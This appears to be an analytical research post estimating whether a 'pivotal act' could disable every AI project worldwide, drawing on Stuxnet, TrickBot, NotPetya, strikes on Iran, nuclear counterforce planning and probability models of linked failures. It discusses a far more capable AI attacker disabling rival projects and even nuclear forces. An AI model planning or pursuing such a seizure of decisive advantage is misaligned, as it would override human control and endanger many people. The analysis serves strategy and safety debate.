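The LessWrong commenter who discussed Stuxnet thought it had destroyed maybe 10% of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Published estimates agree. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to conclude that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 at its peak in November 2009, so it lost between 11% and 12% of them.

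That percentage is uncertain. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% of these centrifuges could fail in a normal year, although the breakages at Natanz came unusually close together. The evidence that Stuxnet caused them is their timing and numbers in its code that match the normal speed of Iran's centrifuges. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment that Stuxnet's code checks for. The breakages were also concentrated in one section of the plant, which had 2,952 centrifuges. If they all happened there, that section lost about a third of its centrifuges.

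Nobody outside the operation knows how many centrifuges the attackers wanted to destroy. Albright and colleagues judged that Stuxnet failed if the goal was to destroy every centrifuge at the plant. If its makers wanted to break a limited number and slow the plant down without anyone noticing, it may have succeeded for a while.

Production barely suffered. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly in the same three months in which inspectors recorded the damage, and stayed at the higher level. According to a February 2011 follow-up by Albright's institute, reported in the newspaper Dawn, Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce spare centrifuges but had not slowed the growth of Iran's uranium stockpile. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) describes hundreds of replacement machines arriving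 at the plant despite international sanctions that banned Iran from buying nuclear equipment. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, reports that the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

Some researchers doubt that Stuxnet achieved anything. Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London saw no setback to enrichment in the period, though she conceded that it might have grown even faster without the attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she argues that the attack may have helped Iran, because it made the Iranians more careful while the rest of the world believed their programme was in trouble. There is also some evidence that Stuxnet had an effect. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) found that the plant was producing more but had become less efficient, whatever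 the cause, and needed disproportionately more centrifuges than a year earlier to produce its 150 kilograms a month.

The value of p for Stuxnet depends on what counts as a target. If each centrifuge was a target, the success rate was about 12%, but if the target was Iran's ability to enrich uranium, the attack failed. A pivotal act has to disable a rival laboratory's ability to continue its project, because a laboratory that loses an eighth of its chips can keep working.

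### The TrickBot takedown

TrickBot was a network of infected computers that criminals used to steal passwords and spread ransomware. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained an American court order against the network and, with partners in several countries, began disabling the servers that controlled it. Microsoft first identified 69 servers and disabled 62. The operators responded by adding 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. By 18 October it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers, or 94%.

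This is very close to the 95% in the running example, and the attackers had legal backing and the support of much of the industry. N can also change during an attack. The operators nearly doubled the number of targets while Microsoft was working through the first list, and the final count of 128 includes only the servers that Microsoft found.

The eight surviving servers probably mattered less than TrickBot's operators, who still had their software and skills. In February 2021, four months after the takedown, the security company Check Point ranked TrickBot the most common malware in the world. The operators abandoned it about a year later.

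Microsoft expected TrickBot's operators to rebuild and had not promised to destroy it for good. One of its main concerns was that ransomware might disrupt the American election that November, so hampering TrickBot for a few weeks counted as a success. An attacker who needed TrickBot never to return would have failed even after disabling the same 94%.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones to attack bases for Russia's long-range bombers, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine had prepared the attack for about 18 months and achieved almost complete surprise. The plan covered five bases. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged that aircraft had caught fire at two of them, in the Murmansk and Irkutsk regions, and claimed to have repelled the attacks on the other three.

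Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. American officials estimated that up to 20 aircraft were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Even by Ukraine's figures, around two thirds of the missile carriers survived, and within a week Russian bombers were launching cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities again. The destroyed aircraft were a lasting loss, however, because Russia no longer builds most of these models.

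Ukraine wanted to weaken the bomber force and show that distant bases were vulnerable, which did not require destroying the whole fleet. Most observers thought it had succeeded brilliantly. The conditions were very favourable, since the targets were large, fixed and visible from space, and the attackers chose the moment. Even so, they may have done serious damage at only two of the five bases.

### The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites

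Iran's enrichment plants are the targets most like frontier data centres, since they are large, expensive industrial sites with known locations. The Jerusalem Post (2026) counted four that Iran had declared to the IAEA. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) states that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all but the newest plant, at Isfahan. Iran had told the IAEA about that plant shortly before the strikes, and inspectors have never been inside it.

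The attack looks like a complete success against the older plants, and the damage has lasted. RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 16 months after the attack, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no sign of work to repair or rebuild the sites. Satellites had photographed a new roof over a ruined building at Natanz in January 2026, but the plant would need much more than a roof to work again. Grossi also cautioned that satellite images cannot replace inspections.

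A nuclear weapons programme needs uranium as well as plants, and nobody outside Iran can say what happened to the uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons require. PBS News quoted Grossi warning that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of this stock. The agency had also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material.

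Some of the highly enriched uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The strikes hit the entrance, but diplomats told The Jerusalem Post that the complex seemed largely unharmed. The Institute for Science and International Security, which published the Stuxnet estimate, suspects that Iran may also have moved uranium out of the main Natanz site during the fighting. It bases this suspicion partly on recent work to harden the entrances of a nearby tunnel.

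The status of Iran's equipment is almost as uncertain as that of its uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) noted in June that the IAEA could not report on the status of Iran's centrifuges. Israel National News cited a late-2025 IAEA report that said the strikes had left 13 nuclear facilities unaffected and inspectors had visited only some of them.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, with the stated aim of preventing it from building a bomb. Reuters (2026) reported that after three months the IAEA's assessment of the nuclear programme had changed little. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) says that the fighting hit nuclear facilities again, while The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026)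 says that there have been no major strikes on them since June 2025. Both may be right if the later strikes were small. But the war made the programme harder to monitor, because the IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran when the fighting began. By November, inspectors had returned only to the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

The attackers thus seem to have succeeded against the buildings, but they don't know whether they did against the stockpile. An attack on AI developers could easily end the same way. Data centres are at least as hard to move as enrichment plants, but a model's weights are much easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium. The weights fit on a few storage drives, and a developer can keep copies in several countries.

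### A near-complete success

Britain's wartime campaign against German spies is one of the few in which an attacker tried to get every target and almost succeeded. The security service, MI5, tried to catch every German agent in the country and recruit as many as it could as double agents. John Masterman, who chaired the committee that supervised the double agents, wrote in 1945 that Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". German records examined after the war supported his claim, showing that every agent Germany had sent to Britain had surrendered or been captured, with one likely exception.

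The exception was a Dutchman who used the name Jan Willem Ter Braak. He landed by parachute in the autumn of 1940 and lived in Cambridge for about five months. He then ran out of money and shot himself, and the British identified him as a spy only after his death. There is no sign that he did any harm.

Germany never rebuilt an independent spy network in Britain during the war, and in 1944 the double agents helped mislead Germany about where the Allies would land in France.

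MI5 had advantages that an attacker of AI projects would lack. The spies arrived a few at a time, on an island with strict wartime controls, and the British were reading many of the German intelligence service's messages. Agents already under British control often heard about new arrivals. MI5 could also tolerate missing somebody for a while. Ter Braak was loose for five months, but a single spy with a radio could not have won the war for Germany. MI5 could not be sure it had caught nearly everyone until it saw the German records, and someone carrying out a pivotal act would need to know much sooner.

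### Estimating p from these cases

Five campaigns are far too few to give a reliable success rate. Even if they were a random sample and none was a complete success, a true rate of complete success as high as 45% would still produce five failures in a row about one time in 20. The sample also isn't random, because these campaigns are famous for being spectacular, revealing or both. A secret operation that disabled all its targets might never become public, and neither might one that failed at the first step. We can't tell which kind is more common, so we don't know whether a success rate based on the famous campaigns would be too high or too low.

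A low share of disabled targets may reflect the attackers' goals rather than the limits of their ability. Microsoft and Ukraine could count partial damage as a victory, and the makers of Stuxnet may have been content with it too. MI5 wanted to disable every target, and it disabled the largest share.

All the attackers were also human. A much more capable AI might find targets that intelligence agencies miss and disable them more reliably, so the cases cannot set an upper limit on p. Still, they give a rough idea of what skilled, well-funded people can achieve, and a p of 0.999 would be far higher than that.

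These cases are better evidence about recovery than about p. TrickBot came back because its people, software and skills survived. Natanz kept producing because Iran had replacement centrifuges. The older enrichment plants have stayed shut because they are hard to rebuild, and perhaps also because Iran expects that anyone who bombed them once would do so again. The difficulty of replacing a large data centre is somewhere in between. Huawei's site at Horinger took about 20 months to go from land clearing to its first working building, so an attacker who destroyed it might gain a year or two. But the developer could rent chips elsewhere and resume work much sooner if its staff and weights survived.

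### How easy would it be to sabotage an AI project?

Some strategists think states could stop each other's AI projects fairly easily. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks) can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because of the "relative ease" of spying on and sabotaging such projects.

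Their argument depends on how exposed large data centres are. No state can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also be hard to cool and expand, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Even when finished, it would have little protection against hackers or a disloyal employee.

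In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotaging AI projects would be reliable. They write that a nuclear strike is almost certain to devastate its target, whereas attacks on AI projects are still theoretical. A cyberattack might not stop development completely. The victim could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move training to another one or spread it over many, and a determined military programme might put its machines underground despite the cost. This matters for deterrence because attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, and a state that doubts the attack would work has less reason to take that risk.

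They also question whether rivals would know when to attack. AI progress is gradual, so there may be no obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable, and a state could hide some of its work. Stealing the leader's weights may also be more attractive than destroying its hardware. China, for example, might keep up with the United States this way. Theft would help deterrence by narrowing the gap between rivals, but it would also create another target for a pivotal act.

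Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, and they think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could address these vulnerabilities, but doing so would take time and money that it needs to stay ahead.

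Hendrycks and Khoja also lower the standard that sabotage has to meet. They argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, as long as it holds back the most dangerous projects for some years while states work out a more stable arrangement. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Both sides of the debate can use this comparison. The bombing shut Iran's main enrichment plants for well over a year, but the highly enriched uranium is still missing, and the attackers were at war with Iran again within nine months.

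*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, applies the theory to the United States as the leader and China as the rival. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it will then attack, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down, which multiply to about 25%. This estimate mostly concerns what governments would choose to do, so it can't be used as a value for p. But the attack's goal is modest, since it only has to delay one country's AI development by at least six months to count as effective.

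A pivotal act is much harder than deterrence because it must stop every project, not just the leader. If three states each try to disable the leading project and each has an independent 60% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival considers it too dangerous. But if one attacker has an independent 60% chance against each of three projects, the chance of stopping all three is 22%, and with 30 projects it is practically zero. The best-shot rule therefore favours the attackers in deterrence but the rivals in a pivotal act, where only one project has to survive.

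The arguments that sabotage is easy also apply mainly to the largest projects. States following MAIM can mostly ignore a project whose chips would fit in an ordinary building, and under the proposal they would spare data centres that only run everyday AI services. A pivotal act might have to disable both kinds of site, because a project that was years behind the leader would become the new leader if it were the only one left.

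## What changes if the failures are linked?

The 21% chance of total success in the running example depends on the attempts succeeding or failing independently. If the outcomes are linked, the chance can be very different, even with the same 30 targets and the same 95% success rate for each. For example, an attacker who relied on a weakness that all the targets shared might disable either all of them or none. The chance of total success would then be 95%.

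### The possible range

Even someone who knows nothing about the links can set limits on the answer. The chance of disabling every target can't be higher than the chance of disabling the hardest one. The chance that at least one target survives can't be higher than the sum of the targets' separate chances of surviving. Together, these give:

max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N)) ≤ chance of total success ≤ lowest p

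Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935, though they were implicit in George Boole's work on logic in the 1850s. In the running example, the failure rates add up to 1.5, so the chance of total success could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. If p is 0.99, the failure rates add up to 0.3, and the chance of total success is between 70% and 99%.

The chance that all 30 attempts succeed can be as low as zero, even if each one succeeds 95% of the time. Suppose the attacker never has enough resources for all 30 targets and leaves out one or two, chosen at random. Each target then survives only 5% of the time, but at least one always survives.

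When p is 0.99 and failures are independent, the chance of stopping every target is 74%, which is close to the bottom of the range, so links between targets could help the attacker a lot but can't hurt much. The same is true whenever the expected number of survivors is well below one.

The upper limit matters most when a few targets are much harder than the rest. In the earlier example of 27 companies at 0.999 and three state programmes at 0.80, the attacker had a 50% chance of total success if the failures were independent. If they are linked, that chance could be as low as 37% or as high as 80%, depending on the link.

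### Partly shared outcomes

A simple model covers the cases between independence and a completely shared outcome. With probability c, all the targets share one outcome, which is success with probability p. Otherwise, the attempts are independent:

chance of total success = c·p + (1 − c)·p^N

If c is 0.5, the running example gives 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.21, or about 58%. Other values give the following results:

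| c | 30 targets, p = 0.95 | 30 targets, p = 0.99 | 500 targets, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 74% | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 29% | 76% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 86% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 96% | 86% |
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 95% |

With 500 targets, the independent formula makes total success practically impossible, but a c of 0.5 raises the chance to almost one in two. For a given c, the chance never falls below c·p, however many targets there are, which is a serious problem for any argument that relies on the number of targets alone. However, c is the probability that every target shares the same outcome, and it falls as targets are added because a longer list is more likely to include an exception.

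Failures might also be linked within groups of targets. If the 30 targets form five groups, and the attack either succeeds or fails against each group as a whole, the attacker needs only five successes, and the chance of total success is 0.95^5, or 77%. The number of groups then matters more than the number of targets.

Links between failures help the attacker less if it needs near certainty. To have a 99% chance of succeeding against all 30 targets, the attacker can fail at each one at most about once in 3,000 attempts if failures are independent, about once in 1,550 if c is 0.5, and about once in 390 if c is 0.9. Even if failures are perfectly linked, the limit is one in 100.

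Doubt about the attacker's ability has a similar effect. Suppose someone thinks p is equally likely to be 0.999 or 0.90, depending on how capable the attacking AI is. The average is about 0.95, but the chance of succeeding against all 30 targets is the average of 97% and 4%, or about 51%. Raising the average p to the thirtieth power would wrongly give 21%. A critic who says "about 95%" should therefore explain whether this is a stable success rate for each target or an average of two views of the attacker.

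### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or shared weakness makes several parts fail together. The nuclear industry has studied these failures for decades because they can defeat safety systems that rely on backups. For example, a pump and its backup may share a design flaw, or a maintenance team may make the same mistake on both.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to calculate the risk. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from causes that affect the whole group, while the rest are independent. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts. They would fail together once in 10,000 attempts if their failures were independent, but about once in 925 if β were 0.1.

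With each attempt on a target as a part, the model gives:

chance of total success = (1 − βq) × (1 − (1 − β)q)^N

In the running example, this is about 25% if β is 0.1 and 46% if β is 0.5. The second figure is lower than the 58% from the earlier model because every target always has a separate 2.5% chance of surviving, whereas in the earlier model half of all cases have no separate failures. "Half linked" means something different in each model, but in both it more than doubles the attacker's chances.

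The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause affects every part in the group. More detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, allow for causes that affect only some parts. This matters for a pivotal act because a shared weakness that disables 28 of 30 targets still leaves two survivors.

### What AI projects share

Many things could cause several AI projects to fail at once. The projects use some of the same operating systems and open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects that support much of the internet and much of the company's own infrastructure. Anthropic's competitors probably depend on a lot of the same code. Many developers also buy chips from the same few makers and rent computing power from the same cloud providers or, like Anthropic, from a competitor.

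Other features make rival projects less likely to fail together. Developers write private software for their own systems, and some keep sensitive work on isolated networks. Chinese developers increasingly use Chinese chips, so a problem with American hardware might not affect them. An offline backup can survive an attack that destroys everything connected to a network.

State programmes have the strongest reasons to isolate their networks and avoid foreign hardware, so their outcomes may be the least linked, although the attacker most needs links there. In the example with 27 companies and three state programmes, if the companies all share one outcome while the state programmes remain independent, the chance of total success rises only from 50% to 51%, because the state programmes are the main obstacle. If every target had a success rate of 0.95 instead, the same link between 27 of them would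 raise the chance from 21% to 81%.

### NotPetya and the server in Lagos

In 2017 destructive malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The victims were all hit because they did business in Ukraine, where many companies used the same accounting program. Andrew Powell, who became head of information security at the shipping company Maersk the following year, estimated that there were about 600 victims, while his predecessor Adam Banks put the number at 7,000.

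Maersk was among the worst affected. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, Powell says that most of the damage took seven minutes and that the company lost 49,000 laptops. Banks recalls in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* that only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked, so the attack had disabled 99.8% of them.

It also destroyed the main and backup copies of Maersk's directory, the system that keeps track of users and computers and controls access to the network. One copy survived because a power cut had taken its server offline. Banks and Powell both say this server was in Lagos, Nigeria, which makes Lagos more likely than Ghana, the location given in a well-known version of the story. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* attributes the Ghana version to a journalist's reconstruction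 and cautions that it is not an official forensic report.

Maersk flew the drive out of Lagos and used it to rebuild the network. Restoring the directory took nine days, and the whole business took three months to recover fully. In Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed after falling*, Powell credits the Lagos copy with making recovery possible. Banks, who led the response, says only that it saved up to four weeks, which suggests that Maersk would have recovered without it, but more slowly.

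Besides the Lagos server, NotPetya left Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes and storage network untouched, so the company still had backups of much of its data. Those systems escaped because they ran different software, while the Lagos server escaped by luck, because of a power cut. An attacker could plan for differences in software but would struggle to predict a power cut.

About 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM also helped Maersk recover, and companies that had escaped the attack lent it engineers. An AI developer might get similar help after a pivotal act, unless the attacker could prevent it.

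NotPetya is imperfect evidence about a deliberate attempt to destroy one company. Maersk does not seem to have been its intended target, and a more careful attacker might have looked for offline copies. Powell also admits that Maersk was poorly prepared, and a better-prepared company would have had more of those copies.

### The CrowdStrike fault

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Zambia Monitor reported that Mac and Linux devices were unaffected.

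The CrowdStrike fault affected only Windows computers that ran the company's software. It still disrupted banks, shops and railways, because many organisations that provide essential services used that software. A common cause can therefore do enormous damage while leaving almost all machines of the same general type unaffected.

For a single shared flaw to be enough for a pivotal act, it would have to affect every project. If 29 of 30 developers used the same product, a flaw in it might disable all 29, but the attacker would need another way to stop the last one. Shared suppliers also helped spread the repair for CrowdStrike's faulty update. Microsoft worked with CrowdStrike on a fix that could reach many of Microsoft's cloud customers, and consulted Amazon and Google about the best approach.

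### One repair can protect every target

Links between failures change how much the number of survivors varies, but not its average, which stays at 1.5 in the running example. Independent attempts usually leave a few survivors, whereas perfectly linked attempts leave none 95% of the time and all 30 the rest of the time. If somebody found and fixed the shared weakness before the attack, every rival could escape.

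AI is making such discoveries much easier. Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, and about a month later, by 22 May 2026, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

Repairs have been slower. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75, or 14%. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic expected many more repairs because most of the reports were recent, and it thought it had missed some repairs that maintainers hadn't announced.

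Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that so few repairs had followed. He also criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic says publishing them too early would put users at risk. That explanation is reasonable, but without the details, outsiders can't check most of the figures.

AI can also help with repairs. Anthropic says businesses used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could work faster than open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, because they were mostly fixing their own code.

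A pivotal act that relies on a shared flaw fails if even one target has fixed it. Slow repairs therefore help less here than they help most attackers, who can look for victims that haven't installed the fix yet. Suppose each of the 30 targets has an independent 10% chance of having fixed the flaw. The chance that none has is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Small differences in how quickly developers update their software can bring back the compounding that the shared flaw seemed to remove.

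An attacker with a much better AI might know of many flaws and not depend on any one of them. The backlog of unrepaired software makes this plausible. However, Anthropic expected many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and the rivals that a pivotal act must stop are among the most likely to have them. These rivals could use the models to search their own systems for flaws, and Anthropic has already promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future.

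## Can repeated strikes or a far more capable attacker make failure rare enough?

If an attacker can try more than once, and each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the per-target success rate after k attempts is:

p = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If each attempt has a 90% chance of disabling its target, a target survives two attempts once in 100 cases and three attempts once in 1,000. The chance of disabling all 30 targets is therefore 4% with one attempt at each, 74% with two and 97% with three. With the 95% success rate from the running example, a second attempt at each target raises the chance of disabling all 30 from 21% to 93%.

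Repetition works so well because, at 90% per attempt, each further round divides the expected number of survivors by ten. Even with 500 targets, five attempts at each would succeed against all of them 99.5% of the time. An attacker who can see which targets have survived needs to go back to only three of the 30 on average, and would make about 33 attempts in all instead of 90.

### Targets that no attempt can reach

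These figures assume that every target is within reach. An attacker who doesn't know that a project exists will miss it every time, and a bunker too deep for one bomb may be too deep for ten. If h is the probability that a given target is hidden or out of reach, then:

chance of total success = [(1 − h) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)]^N

With 30 targets and a 90% success rate per attempt on those within reach, the results are as follows:

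| Attempts at each target | h = 0 | h = 2% | h = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 74% | 40% | 16% |
| 3 | 97% | 53% | 21% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 55% | 21% |

If each target has a 2% chance of being out of reach, repeated strikes cannot raise the chance of total success above 55%. For a 99% chance of total success, each target's chance of being out of reach would have to be about one in 3,000, so the attacker would need almost perfect knowledge of the world's AI projects before the first strike. Public researchers have found only about half of the world's AI computing capacity.

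The survivors of each round are also more likely than the original targets to be unreachable by any attempt. With h at 2%, a target that has survived one attempt has a 17% chance of being unreachable. The chance rises to 67% after two failed attempts and 95% after three.

The benefit of a second strike therefore depends on why a target is hard to disable. In the earlier example of 27 companies at 0.999 and three state programmes at 0.80, the attacker had a 50% chance of disabling all 30. If the state programmes survive one time in five because the attack is unreliable, a second attempt at every target raises that chance to 88%. If they survive because the attacker can't find them, the chance rises only to 51%.

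The attacker may also stop too soon. Suppose it keeps attacking each target until it believes the target is disabled, but mistakes a surviving target for a disabled one 10% of the time. Even if every target is within reach, each has about a 1.1% chance of surviving, and the chance of disabling all 30 is 72%.

### How nuclear strategists study the problem

Nuclear strategists have worked on a similar problem for decades. A counterforce strike aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. One surviving missile can destroy a city, so the planners face something close to a weakest-link condition.

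Their calculations start from the single-shot kill probability, the chance that one warhead destroys its target. A standard textbook formula is:

1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

R is the greatest distance at which the explosion can destroy the target, and C is the distance from the aim point within which half of all warheads land. If the two are equal, the warhead has a 50% chance of destroying the target. Doubling its accuracy halves C and raises the chance to 94%, and doubling it again makes success practically certain. But if one missile in ten breaks down, a single missile's chance of destroying the target can't exceed 90%, however accurate the warhead is.

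Planners therefore assign several warheads to an important target, preferably from different missiles, so that one missile's breakdown doesn't stop them all. But the warheads still rely on the same estimate of where the target is, and if that is wrong, they will all miss.

Planners assigned some targets far more than two or three warheads. *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (Blair and Chen, 2006) reports that in 1991 the American war plan aimed 69 warheads at a single radar station near Moscow. Planners thought the station was highly resistant to blast, and it controlled interceptors that could shoot down incoming warheads. Across all targets, they wanted an average "damage expectancy" of 80%. If it took 69 independent attempts to reach 80% against the radar, each had about a 2% chance of success, although later warheads would have done better once the interceptors ran out.

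U.S. forces had to be able to destroy at least 70% to 90% of Soviet targets in each of four categories, one of which was nuclear weapons. Blair and Chen use these requirements as evidence that the United States did not deliberately pursue the ability to disarm the Soviet Union. Planners generally aimed for less than 100% because they considered a complete first strike unrealistic. Destroying 80% of the targets would have devastated the Soviet Union, but an attacker with an 80% chance of destroying each of 30 independent targets would destroy them all only about once in 800 attempts.

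### A model of a disarming strike

By the mid-1960s, neither superpower could have disarmed the other. The political scientists Lieber and Press (2016) attribute this to the number of targets and the limited accuracy of missiles at the time. Their earlier paper, *The End of MAD?* (2006), argued that the balance had since changed. It used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to conclude that the United States could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia and China in a first strike. An early response, *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), stressed that the claim covered every Russian launcher.

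The modelled attack on Russia used 2,890 nuclear weapons against 799 targets, an average of 3.6 per target. If each weapon had an independent 90% chance of destroying its target, and the attacker spread them as evenly as possible, the chance of destroying every target would be about 70%. This is only an illustration, since the weapons and targets in the model differed, but it shows how much repeated strikes can improve the odds of destroying every target, even when there are hundreds.

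The model also made assumptions that favoured the attacker, which James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School listed in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), a collection of letters about the article. It assumed that Russia's submarines were in port, its bombers were on a few runways and its mobile missiles were at their bases. It also assumed that the United States had secretly brought its forces to full readiness and that Russia could not launch before the first warheads arrived. Wirtz argued that these assumptions guaranteed a successful US first strike before the analysis had begun.

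Lieber and Press themselves thought an attack on an alerted Russian force would probably fail. They gave a peacetime surprise attack "a reasonable chance of success", but a pivotal act would need a much higher chance.

In *Open to question* (2006), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, accepted that Russia's mobile missiles might rarely go on patrol but thought it a stretch to assume that they never did. By the end of that decade, Russia might have had as few as 150 land-based missiles, but about half would probably have been able to move by road. If each of 75 missiles were away from its base just 1% of the time, independently of the others, they would all be at home only 47% of the time. Missiles that travelled in groups would all be at home more often, but a single group on the road could still defeat the strike.

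The critics disagreed about how much warning Russia would have. Podvig called it impossible that Russian leaders would learn of the attack only when warheads exploded. Blair and Chen agreed that such a large attack would set off the alarm, but they thought accurate missiles from American submarines could probably reach Russia's forces before it launched them. The margin was a few minutes at most and perhaps only seconds, so they considered it reasonable to assume in a model that Russia would launch too late, but foolhardy for American leaders to rely on that assumption.

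Wirtz added that an attack tends to have the best chance of success when a government has the least reason to launch it. In quiet times, a government has little motive to risk nuclear war. In a crisis it may have a motive, but its opponent is then likely to send submarines to sea and move a few missiles out of their bases, which is enough to make complete success much less likely. AI developers might face the same problem, because the closer one of them seemed to be to a decisive advantage, the more reason its rivals would have to prepare.

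In their reply, Lieber and Press said that none of the three letter writers had challenged their finding that the United States could carry out a disarming strike. This is a generous reading of Wirtz's letter, though he offered no rival calculation.

China long relied on a much smaller nuclear force than Russia's. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found it "far from assured". Wu (2019) attributes this to a Chinese nuclear philosophy that relies on the taboo against nuclear use and puts political control ahead of survivability. He considers it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls China's approach "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an opponent must never be confident that a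 strike would succeed completely.

An attacker can't expect total success even if China might fail to retaliate. If there is a 50% chance that a missile survives, neither side can be sure whether China will strike back. Tom Sauer, another of the letter writers in Lantis and colleagues, argued that even one accurate and invulnerable nuclear weapon is enough to deter an attack. The doubt might not deter an AI developer who believed that the alternative was extinction, but the developer would still have an even chance of missing something.

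### Moving targets

The 1991 Gulf War was a test of repeated attacks on mobile targets. Iraq fired about 90 Scud missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and coalition aircraft hunted the launchers for about six weeks. Aircrews reported destroying around 80 launchers, probably more than Iraq had. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official American study of the air campaign, found no conclusive proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys, fuel trucks or other vehicles.

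The hunt probably hindered Iraq, which fired fewer missiles after the opening days. But the coalition had little success against the launchers themselves, even though it controlled the air and could return as often as it liked. It also misjudged its results so badly that an attacker who stopped after 80 reported successes would have thought the job was finished.

Sensors have improved enormously since 1991, and AI can search their images much faster than people can. The Scud hunt is little help in estimating the chance of destroying a large data centre, because a data centre can't move. It is more relevant to the parts of an AI project that can, such as its researchers, spare chips and copies of model weights.

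AI might make a complete counterforce strike easier, but Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened. States can isolate the systems that control their weapons from outside networks. Delaney expects that more speculative physical attacks would still leave some weapons working, potentially dozens. These judgements aren't based on a model or calculation, and they concern early superintelligence. A later system with years to build new weapons might do better.

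### Why a second wave is harder than the first

The first wave of strikes warns the survivors, who can then disconnect their systems, hide copies of their weights and spread their work over more sites. Three attempts give a 97% chance of total success only if later attempts are as likely to work as the first. Suppose the first attempt on each target succeeds 90% of the time, but these precautions reduce the second to 50%. Two attempts then disable each target 95% of the time, so the chance of disabling all 30 is 21%, instead of 74% without the precautions. A third attempt at 50% would raise the 21% to 47%.

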